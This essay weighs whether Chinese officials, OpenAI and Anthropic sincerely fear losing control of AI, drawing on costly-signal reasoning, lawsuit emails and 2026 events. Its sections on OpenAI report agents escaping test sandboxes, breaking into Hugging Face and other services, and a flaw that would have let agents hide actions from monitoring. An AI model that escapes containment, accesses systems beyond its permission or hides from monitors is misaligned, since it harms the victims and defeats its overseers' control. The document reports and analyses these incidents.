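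The Communist Party has its own reason to fear losing control of AI. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system that escaped human control would also have escaped the party's control. The party's desire to control everything makes a fear of uncontrollable machines easier to believe, though people who doubt Chinese warnings often cite that same desire.

None of this shows that the Politburo shares the drafters' concern. Sheehan and Singer make the more modest claim that the framework is useful evidence of thinking in China's AI policy community. A regulator that lists more risks may gain more authority over companies, and the experts who helped draft the framework may have included dangers that their superiors barely thought about.

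### Evidence that the warnings are strategic

The framework also serves China's diplomacy. Its drafters wrote that the first version was meant to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus among governments. Both versions came with an official English translation. According to Sheehan and Singer, the framework lets China lead by example, offering other countries a Chinese approach to AI risks.

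Chinese commentary on the talks with Washington is also concerned with who makes the rules. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, sets out three directions for the dialogue. Two are a shared definition of major risks and a procedure for reporting incidents in which a model escapes control. The third is a wider discussion in which China takes a full part and more countries are heard. A government could want this influence whether or not it feared AI.

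Another suspicion is that China warns of danger to slow the United States. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, as saying that the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in that position would benefit if American companies paused while its own continued.

The Chinese side's requests would hardly slow anyone, which is a problem for this argument. Xi called for communication and coordination, and Yuyuan Tantian's post is about definitions and reporting. A joint freeze would also leave China behind, so it would help China catch up only if it bound American companies more tightly than Chinese ones. To show that Beijing is trying to slow its rival, one would need evidence that it has proposed such an unequal freeze or plans to evade a joint one.

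The strongest sceptical argument is that Chinese officials' idea of AI safety includes political control of content. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the framework lists politically unwelcome content among the risks. Sheehan and Singer find that control of such content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far. A foreign reader who sees China's strict rules on "AI safety" may therefore credit it with preventing runaway systems when officials were mostly regulating speech.

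Sheehan and Singer cautiously defend the framework as serious, but they describe China's earlier talk of safety as "predominantly symbolic rhetoric". They think the framework's greater technical detail may show that the government is starting to give safety real weight.

### Which tests separate belief from strategy

Comparing the Chinese and foreign-language texts of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen reveals little about whether he meant them. The Chinese wording in UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, a Taiwanese newspaper report based on Xinhua, closely matches the English. Xinhua prepared both for publication, so they would match whether or not Xi was worried. Commentary not translated for foreigners, such as Hong's guide, is better evidence.

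Continued rapid development is also a poor test of sincerity. The Chinese government wants to spread AI throughout the economy and the state under its AI+ plan, and Sheehan and Singer judge that it gives development more weight than risk in both words and practice. As in the two-player game, racing a rival that has not stopped is evidence against overwhelming fear but does not distinguish moderate fear from indifference. The same reasoning applies to the United States, which is also racing.

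Binding rules on loss of control can distinguish sincere belief from strategic signalling much better. China's standards for labelling AI-generated content don't help, because a government that cared only about information would want them too. The framework is voluntary, like the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Ten days after releasing it, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, its use and the scale of that use. A standard that required developers to test for loss of control and withhold any model that failed would slow Chinese companies down and cost them money.

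In an example with invented figures, an observer starts with a 0.30 probability that China's leaders sincerely fear losing control of AI. The probability that leaders would let a regulator publish detailed domestic guidance is 0.7 if they have this fear and 0.4 if they don't, so the guidance raises the observer's probability to about 0.43. If the probability that they would impose a burdensome binding rule is 0.3 with the fear and 0.03 without it, such a rule would raise the observer's probability to about 0.88. Without the rule, it would fall only to about 0.35, because most leaders who fear losing control would also hold back, for fear of losing ground to American companies.

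Spending on safety research would be a good test of sincerity if observers could see what it funded. A large budget for *anquan* might go mostly to content filters and defence against hackers, which a government would want anyway. Research on whether people can detect a deceptive model, or shut down one that has spread across several data centres, would be much stronger evidence, especially if the government did not advertise it.

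Developers' evaluations have a similar weakness. A company can publish a test that its model was always going to pass. But a Chinese company that reported its model had tried to avoid being shut down would embarrass itself and might delay the product. Sheehan and Singer judge that China's system for evaluating the risks of the most advanced models is less developed than the American one, but they describe a growing group of Chinese organisations doing this work. The gap may be due to a later start and an immature science of measurement, so it is only weak evidence that Chinese officials do not take the danger seriously.

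### How Chinese commentators read American warnings

Chinese observers have to make the same judgement about Americans. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the dialogue with China should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Two days later, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, argued that Washington's calls for cooperation were contradicted by its restrictions on high-technology exports to China. The editorial still supported the dialogue.

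On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg story published by Mint, reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was therefore arranging safety talks with China while his department was limiting China's computing power.

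The American restrictions do not prove that American talk of shared danger is a cover for holding China back, though a Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that it is. For the same reason, China's race to develop AI does not prove that it is indifferent to the danger. An American official who feared uncontrollable AI, and trusted American companies more than Chinese ones, would want both the talks and the restrictions. The restrictions would also appeal to an official who wanted only supremacy, and who might agree to the talks because they require little sacrifice.

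Trump's statements are harder to reconcile. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and calling the technology "almost completely good", though he added that "we have to watch it". UDN reported that after meeting Xi, he told Fox News that both leaders wanted AI regulated for safety reasons. Anyone who judges Xi by comparing what he tells different audiences would have to judge Trump the same way. Trump may object only to international rules, or he may have told each audience what suited the occasion.

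Chinese military researchers seem to make little distinction between American companies and the American state. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, they repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power (Xiao, 2025). If Chinese officials think the same way, they may read an American company's warning about its own model as a sign of what the Pentagon will soon have.

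### What Washington could do to be believed

Even if Chinese leaders accepted that Americans sincerely fear losing control of AI, they might still fear what the United States would do with AI that it did control. Patell and Guest (2026) examine this second fear in *Demonstrating Restraint*, considering a future in which the United States gains AI that would let it defeat any rival and keep that position indefinitely. They think it is unclear whether this is possible, but a government that believed it was coming might attack first to prevent it.

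They propose a strategy of restraint, in which the United States would decide not to threaten a rival's survival, even if AI made this easy, and would find ways to make that decision believable. They discuss costly signals and what they call foreclosure guarantees, which are actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy its rivals' independence.

An American president could send a costly signal by publicly committing the government to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty. Patell and Guest see two problems with this idea.

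The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that AI could change how much the penalty for breaking the promise matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that the penalty is 20 and that an aggressive president would gain 10 by subduing China today. The president keeps the promise. If powerful AI later raises the gain to 500, the same president breaks it. An aggressive president could foresee this, make the promise now and wait, so the promise would not help Chinese leaders tell an aggressive president from a restrained one. American voters might not even punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival if the United States seemed to benefit.

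The second, the type shift problem, is that a government's intentions can change. A president may be sincere, then leave office or become more ambitious as victory gets closer. Even proof that the current president is sincere would not remove a Chinese leader's fear of the next administration.

In early December 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said in Washington, "We are not pursuing the strangulation of China," and denied seeking regime change. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) also quotes him as insisting on "a favorable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific". His reassurance is weak evidence of American intentions because he was not speaking about AI in particular, and an official with hostile plans could have said the same. The regular meetings between the American and Chinese militaries that autumn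 are slightly better evidence, because they take some continuing effort, but they have little bearing on what a much stronger United States would do later.

A foreclosure guarantee would not require trusting anyone's intentions. Patell and Guest's list includes hardware that prevents the development of AI with certain capabilities. If American chips could not train a system able to disable China's nuclear forces, and nobody could remove the restriction, a later president who wanted to use such a system would not have one. But Chinese inspectors would have to confirm that the restriction worked and that the United States had no unrestricted chips elsewhere, and American officials would have to allow the inspections. The United States would also have to know in advance which capabilities were dangerous.

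Patell and Guest admit that restraint would probably fail to reassure a rival that was certain of both American dominance and American hostility. They think real governments will be less certain, so the American measures would not have to be fully convincing. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that such dominance is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would reach it first, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then use that dominance against China's survival. Multiplying these gives a 10 per cent danger. If the leaders would consider a preventive attack only when the danger exceeded 8 per cent, reducing the last figure to 30 per cent would be enough, because the danger would fall to 7.5 per cent.

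Some experts reject the idea. Patell and Guest cite Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), who claim that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Others may object that Washington should not make concessions to adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that restraint is meant to protect Americans from a war, and that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning.

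### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments began a formal exchange on AI in September 2026, when vice-premier He Lifeng and Bessent held a first dialogue during trade talks in the United States. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman announced the dialogue on 24 September, according to National Business Daily's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington that week, both sides said they would continue the dialogue and create a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents.

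The American and Chinese official texts differed in wording, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and called the subject super intelligence, while the Chinese text said "in November 2026" and called it AI. Trump claimed that Xi seemed to like the name "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that China's foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American wording. The disagreement was trivial, but it shows why one government's account of a meeting shouldn't count as evidence of what the other believes.

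Agreeing to set up the channel is weak evidence that either side is afraid. A government that thought loss of control was imaginary would still want to hear about its rival's accidents and have a way to deny responsibility for its own. The details of the channel matter more than the agreement. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text would define an incident and "who sits at each end". Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Yuyuan Tantian's post raised the same issues and added deadlines and consequences for failing to report.

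In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems, including an Australian government health data portal. If American AI agents entered a Chinese power company's network in the same way, Chinese officials would need such a channel to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack.

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi may have reached an understanding about military AI. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. VOA noted that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how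 the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

The leaders' meeting does not seem to have been the promised exchange, because on 24 November, five days after it, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in a Chinese financial publication, still described the next dialogue as due that month. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an undated report that names no source, gives the date as the 27th, meaning 27 November from the context. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether officials met that day, and no result is publicly known. The November deadline is therefore not yet evidence for or against either government's sincerity. Even a missed deadline would be weak evidence, since the two sides were also quarrelling over chips and trade.

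The channel's first real use would be much more informative. If Chinese officials were the first to tell the Americans that a Chinese model had escaped its developer's control, they would reveal a weakness to their main rival. The same would be true of an American report to Beijing. A government that wanted only the appearance of cooperation would probably keep quiet. Silence would be harder to interpret, because it could also mean that there was no incident to report or that officials feared the other side would exploit the information. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in a crisis would depend on how well it protected such information.

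## OpenAI's private letters, public warnings and conduct

A lawsuit made many of the OpenAI founders' early private letters public within about ten years, whereas historians may wait decades to read what Xi Jinping's colleagues tell each other about AI. OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders included Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. Musk left in 2018 and later started a competitor. In 2024 he filed the lawsuit, claiming that OpenAI's leaders had put profit ahead of their duty to the public.

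Both sides have published letters to support their case. The letters are better evidence of what the founders thought about Google, money and each other than of how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

### What the founders told each other

In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. On 25 May he emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI under a nonprofit, which would support all regulation. The email is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of court filings and company releases.

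This reasoning leads a frightened player to race in the two-player game, since the rival will build the technology anyway and the player expects to be more careful. Altman expressed this belief before he had an AI company to defend, so he did not invent it later as an excuse. But he did not tell Musk how dangerous he thought Google's AI would be, and someone who only wanted to build AI first could have written the same email.

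A month later Altman proposed that the laboratory create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because he thought spreading the technology widely would be safest. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still argued that a handful of companies should not control superintelligence. His consistency over eleven years is some evidence that he believes this, though the view also suits a company that wants as many users as possible.

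The founders' public and private statements differed more over openness. At its launch OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Less than a month later Sutskever wrote to the other founders about an essay which argued that openness could help somebody unscrupulous build an unsafe AI. VentureBeat reported in 2024 that he had explained that the "open" in the company's name did not necessarily mean open source. He expected OpenAI to share less as it got closer to building AI, but for the time being he favoured sharing everything, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" to the email, which OpenAI published in 2024.

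In a private email, Sutskever gave a strategic reason for OpenAI's stated policy of openness and a safety reason for eventually dropping it. He did not expect customers or regulators to see the email, so the safety reason is fairly good evidence that he took the danger seriously. The email also shows that the founders told the public less than they told each other about how long the openness would last.

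According to OpenAI's March 2024 release, the founders had concluded by early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Sutskever was more optimistic in July 2017, writing that less than $10 billion of hardware in total might be enough, according to OpenAI's December 2024 release. Donations were far below either sum. Fortune (2024) reported that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI says that Musk and the other founders agreed in 2017 that the next step was a for-profit company.

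Altman gave the public a different impression in 2017, when he explained why OpenAI was a nonprofit by saying, "We don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders." Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written by campaigners against the company's restructuring, quotes the remark. If he made it before the talks about a for-profit company began, he was describing a policy that later changed, but if he made it during them, he and his co-founders were already planning to abandon that policy.

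The talks failed over control. On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman, objecting to a structure that could give Musk sole power over AGI. They noted that Musk feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, and argued that OpenAI should not make one possible under Musk. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Since two people who worked closely with Altman had to ask him this, an outsider is unlikely to judge his motives much better by studying his speeches.

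Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. The letter therefore put an important source of money at risk, which makes the objection more credible. But Sutskever and Brockman would have written much the same letter whether they feared too much power in one person's hands or just didn't want to work for Musk.

Altman has since warned publicly about concentrated power. In a post on 14 September 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), he described two ways that AI could go very badly: humans could lose control of the future to AI, or power could end up with a single person or company. His co-founders had raised the second danger in private nine years earlier, so OpenAI did not invent the concern for the politics of 2026.

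### How far the letters can be trusted

Founders usually want something when they write to each other, so their private letters need to be read with caution. In May 2015 Altman wanted Musk's support for a new laboratory. Musk had already warned in public that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so an appeal to fear of Google was likely to work on him whether or not Altman shared the fear. In early 2018 Musk told the other founders that Tesla, his car company, was the only path that could hope to rival Google. He may well have believed this, but he was also proposing to merge OpenAI into Tesla.

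The two sides in the lawsuit also chose what to publish. OpenAI released its first emails within days of being sued, choosing ones in which Musk supported raising huge sums, such as his advice that "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." In January 2026, Musk's lawyers quoted from Brockman's private journal, which they had obtained through the court. The entry, from late 2017, was about whether a commitment to the nonprofit would have been a lie if the founders set up a for-profit company three months later.

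OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking, including in a passage about himself. His filing claimed that he had wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially philanthropic", but in a longer version of his 2017 remarks he discussed a change from a nonprofit to a B-corp or C-corp, both kinds of for-profit company. Either side's selection would have misled a reader who saw only that one.

The journal is better evidence of belief than the letters, because Brockman was not trying to persuade anyone else, though he may have been trying to persuade himself. But the disputed entries are about the company's structure, so even if Musk's lawyers read them correctly, they do not show that Brockman misled anyone about the danger of AI.

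The subject of the lawsuit also helps explain why the published letters contain so little about catastrophe. The lawyers were looking for letters about promises, money and ownership. A long exchange about the probability of human extinction would have been useless to both sides, so its absence from the exhibits is poor evidence that the founders never had such an exchange.

The court unsealed thousands of pages before the trial in April 2026. According to *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026), they included parts of depositions by Altman, Sutskever, Brockman and two former directors. Sutskever testified that in 2023 he had written a 52-page memo for the company's independent directors, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". This is a good reason to give less weight to any claim that depends only on Altman's word. However, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading colleagues,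 not of inventing the danger from AI, which Sutskever himself believed in.

Exhibits at the trial also indicated that Musk had largely drafted OpenAI's mission. The mission's language is therefore better evidence of what Musk thought in 2015 than of what Altman thought. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said the case was partly about whether the jury would find the witnesses credible. But the legal question was whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, and answering it could not establish whether the founders feared AI.

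### GPT-2 and the extinction statement

OpenAI first made news by withholding a model in February 2019. The company said it would not yet release the full version of GPT-2, which could write plausible paragraphs of text, because people might use it for spam, impersonation or fake news. It released larger and larger versions over the following months, then the full model in November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

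Some researchers thought OpenAI delayed GPT-2's full release as a publicity stunt. OpenAI had no product based on the model, so the delay cost it little revenue, and newspapers around the world wrote about the model that was supposedly too dangerous to release. An insincere company could easily have done the same. But the private record makes sincerity more likely, because Sutskever wrote to the other founders in 2016, three years before OpenAI had GPT-2 to advertise, that the company should become less open as its systems improved.

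In April 2026 Altman recalled that OpenAI had been "nervous" about releasing GPT-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and called this "a misplaced worry". A chief executive has some reason not to admit such mistakes, but this admission did OpenAI little harm because Altman also credited the episode with leading to the company's strategy of iterative deployment, releasing systems step by step so that society can adapt. OpenAI was most likely sincerely worried about GPT-2 and overestimated the danger.

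In May 2023, Altman, Sutskever and the Chinese scientists Zeng Yi and Zhang Yaqin all signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. About a week earlier, Altman, Sutskever and Brockman had proposed international oversight of superintelligence. According to The Decoder, they warned that applying similar standards to "technology far below this bar" would dilute the focus on superintelligence.

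Meanwhile, OpenAI was lobbying to soften the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. In September 2022 it sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not in itself a high-risk system. Time published the paper the following June. On 24 May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, but he took this back within days.

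Critics found it hypocritical for OpenAI to warn of extinction while resisting regulation. The company's position was at least consistent, since it wanted strict rules for future systems and lighter ones for the systems it was already selling. This position also cost OpenAI the least, because future systems did not yet bring in any money. Someone who feared only superintelligence would have lobbied the same way as someone using it to distract officials from current products. In 2015, when Altman had no products, he told Musk that their laboratory would "aggressively support all regulation".

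The lobbying is therefore weak evidence either way. A better test would be whether OpenAI accepted expensive restrictions once its models became dangerous by its own standards, which did not happen until 2026.

### The report that angered Altman

In October 2023, CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, its report on costly signals in AI. One case study compared OpenAI with its competitor Anthropic. Helen Toner, a co-author, was also on OpenAI's board.

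OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a long document describing the model's dangers and the company's attempts to reduce them. It had spent about six months on this work before the release. Toner and her co-authors considered the system card a costly signal because OpenAI had delayed a valuable product and then publicised its faults. But they thought the company had overshadowed that signal by launching ChatGPT four months earlier, which seemed to push other companies into a race.

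Anthropic developed its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT came out, but held it back until other companies had released similar products. *Decoding Intentions* described this as a costly signal of restraint, because Anthropic gave up early revenue to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that seemed to follow ChatGPT's release.

An outsider could have suspected that the delay had a practical cause, since a young company may hold back a product because it lacks the staff or computers to serve customers. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* makes the related point that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional. OpenAI's signal was easier to check because anybody could read the system card and test GPT-4 against it.

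Altman complained that Toner had criticised OpenAI's safety work and praised a competitor's. He told colleagues that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight, at a time when American regulators were investigating the company. Toner has since said Altman lied to other directors to get her removed. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat.

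Altman's angry reaction to the report does not show whether he was sincere about safety. A chief executive who cared only about the company's image would have been angry, but so would one who cared about safety and thought the comparison unfair. His reaction does show that he considered a reputation for safety valuable, so even an insincere company would have had a reason to seek one.

### The training pauses of August and September 2026

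In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level it classed as critical.

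On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at the time, but smaller runs and work on customer products continued.

OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total, but estimated that its expanded monitoring needed about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The monitoring may be better evidence of sincerity than the pause, because OpenAI has to keep paying for it as long as it trains such models, though outsiders cannot yet check that it does.

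A company would almost certainly have paused after its models attacked other companies if it feared losing control of them, and probably even if it did not, because another attack could have brought lawsuits, driven away customers or damaged its own network. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI insisted the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. The finding about Astra somewhat supports this, but OpenAI paused only after the breach.

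Invented probabilities can illustrate how much this matters. An observer starts with a 0.50 probability that OpenAI is sincere. If a sincere company would pause after such an attack with probability 0.95 and an insincere one with probability 0.80, the pause raises the observer's estimate only to 0.54. If OpenAI had instead paused in June, before anything had gone wrong, the estimate would have risen to 0.91, assuming that 30 per cent of sincere companies and 3 per cent of insincere ones would have done the same.

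In the broader September pause, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the 11-day pause, OpenAI instructed teams of agents to try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as admitting that some agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI said it repaired these flaws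 before resuming training.

OpenAI could have announced a pause without doing any of this work, and the results were embarrassing. Both facts make it less likely that the pause was only for show. They do not prove that the company feared a catastrophe, since any company with valuable secrets would want to know how an intruder could move through its network.

Outsiders have checked only part of this. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October. OpenAI still took a risk by letting in reviewers who were free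 to publish such unflattering findings.

OpenAI later used the September pause to support its public warnings. In a statement on 30 November it said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and complained that it often had to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. The pause probably did only modest harm to its competitive position, because it lasted 11 days, about 3 per cent of a year. But the complaint describes a real problem. In the two-player game, a moderately frightened player who cannot see whether the rival has stopped will keep racing, so the short pause is weak evidence that OpenAI was not afraid.

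### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Beaumont, the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to balance this against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised.

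OpenAI lost some weeks of sales. On 17 November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported. Customers waited about two to seven weeks longer than originally planned for a better model, and could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

A company interested only in profit might have made the same decision. If the delay cost $600 million in sales, and releasing the model carried a 10 per cent chance of an accident costing $10 billion in damages and lost business, the expected loss from the release would be $1 billion. The delay would then be cheaper even for a company that dismissed the risk of human extinction. OpenAI already had reason to worry about its liability, since it has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

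Public pressure is another possible explanation. The announcement came one day before AI company executives, including Brockman, were due at the White House. But the Wall Street Journal reported the delay first, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date. Beaumont also reports that the concerns came from the company's own researchers.

Withholding a model from customers does little to prevent a loss of control that starts inside the laboratory, where the agents escaped in July. A company that feared such an event would also restrict its own use of the model, even though customers would never notice. OpenAI did some of this in August, when it began to require monitoring whenever staff ran Astra with tools. These internal restrictions are better evidence of fear than the cancelled release, if OpenAI keeps to them when they slow its research.

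### Calls for rules that bind everyone

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules for AI, according to Reuters. OpenAI gave up nothing by making the call. The rules might be expensive, but they would also bind its competitors, and a large company can usually afford compliance more easily than a small one. National rules might also spare OpenAI from following a different law in each state. As in the two-player game, a company that thought the danger was imaginary could still prefer joint restraint to a race.

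The content of the proposed rules is more informative, because an insincere company would favour tests that it expected to pass and expected its rivals to fail. In OpenAI's statement of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

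They suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). If a model gives every word that actually comes next a probability of 1 in 20, its perplexity is 20, and if it improves to 1 in 10, its perplexity falls to 10. Formally, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some improvements, such as those from reasoning in steps, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on TechCrunch. A model that solves harder problems by writing out its working may be no better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI has published its perplexity figures over time despite their commercial sensitivity, but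 they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

The proposed test for passing the first threshold is more convincing. It would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI says it has found that this gets harder as models improve, so it is proposing a test that its own future models might fail. But Altman and Brockman did not explain who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. They also published the statement hours after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, presented proposals for legislation, and may not have wanted a competitor to lead the debate.

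They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. This is a serious commitment, but OpenAI named no penalty for breaking it and would apparently judge for itself whether it had.

In May 2015 Altman thought it almost impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Limits on superintelligence make sense only if companies and governments can stop each other, at least temporarily. He may have changed his mind because of what OpenAI's agents did in July. His interests have also changed. In 2015 he wanted to catch up with Google, but in 2026 a limit that applied to everyone could help OpenAI stay among the leaders.

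## Anthropic's warnings and what they cost

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the probability that AI will destroy humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). His company also builds some of the most capable AI models in the world. Its shares began trading in New York on 19 November 2026, valuing the company at about $2 trillion. Amodei seems to have an excellent reason not to build such models if he believes his figure, and the approaching share sale gave him an excellent reason to stop repeating it if he doesn't.

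On 1 June Anthropic announced that it had confidentially sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission a draft registration statement for a public share sale. Three days later its research institute published a paper recommending that the world keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out that both companies had issued warnings, released new models and filed to sell shares within the same fortnight. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that it would be wrong to call this hypocrisy. The timing proves little about whether the warnings were sincere, because Amodei had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, long before Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

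### Why a company that fears AI might build it

Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming whatever one company does, so it is better for cautious developers to lead. Altman made much the same argument to Musk in 2015, with Google as the rival. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told Channel 4 News that it was good that Anthropic at least warned of the dangers. But he was not convinced that it should carry on just because China might otherwise get there first. His alternative was to "just try and slow everything down anyway".

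This disagreement depends on what would happen if Anthropic stopped. If its rivals carried on at the same speed, the world would lose a careful competitor and gain very little time. If competition from Anthropic is making its rivals hurry, its departure might slow everyone down. The bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz have argued about a version of this question, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander supports working for a global pause, but he thinks that pressing individual companies to stop regardless of their rivals would leave the world worse off if the global pause never came. Mowshowitz replies that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. Both men take the danger seriously, so people who fear AI can still disagree about whether a company should quit.

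As in the two-player game, anyone who accepts this argument will race, however frightened they are. A company that cared only about profit would also race, and would find the argument convenient to make. Anthropic's work on leading models is therefore almost no evidence about whether it means what it says.

Unlike an explanation based on greed, the argument predicts that a careful leader will at some point use its lead to work on safety. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous essay on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. CA23 acknowledges that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices but considers the strategy deeply flawed, partly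 because the lead may turn out to be less than a month. If so, even a sincere Anthropic would have very little time for this research, and outsiders might not notice the pause.

### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He argued that the industry should improve its models more slowly, and that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

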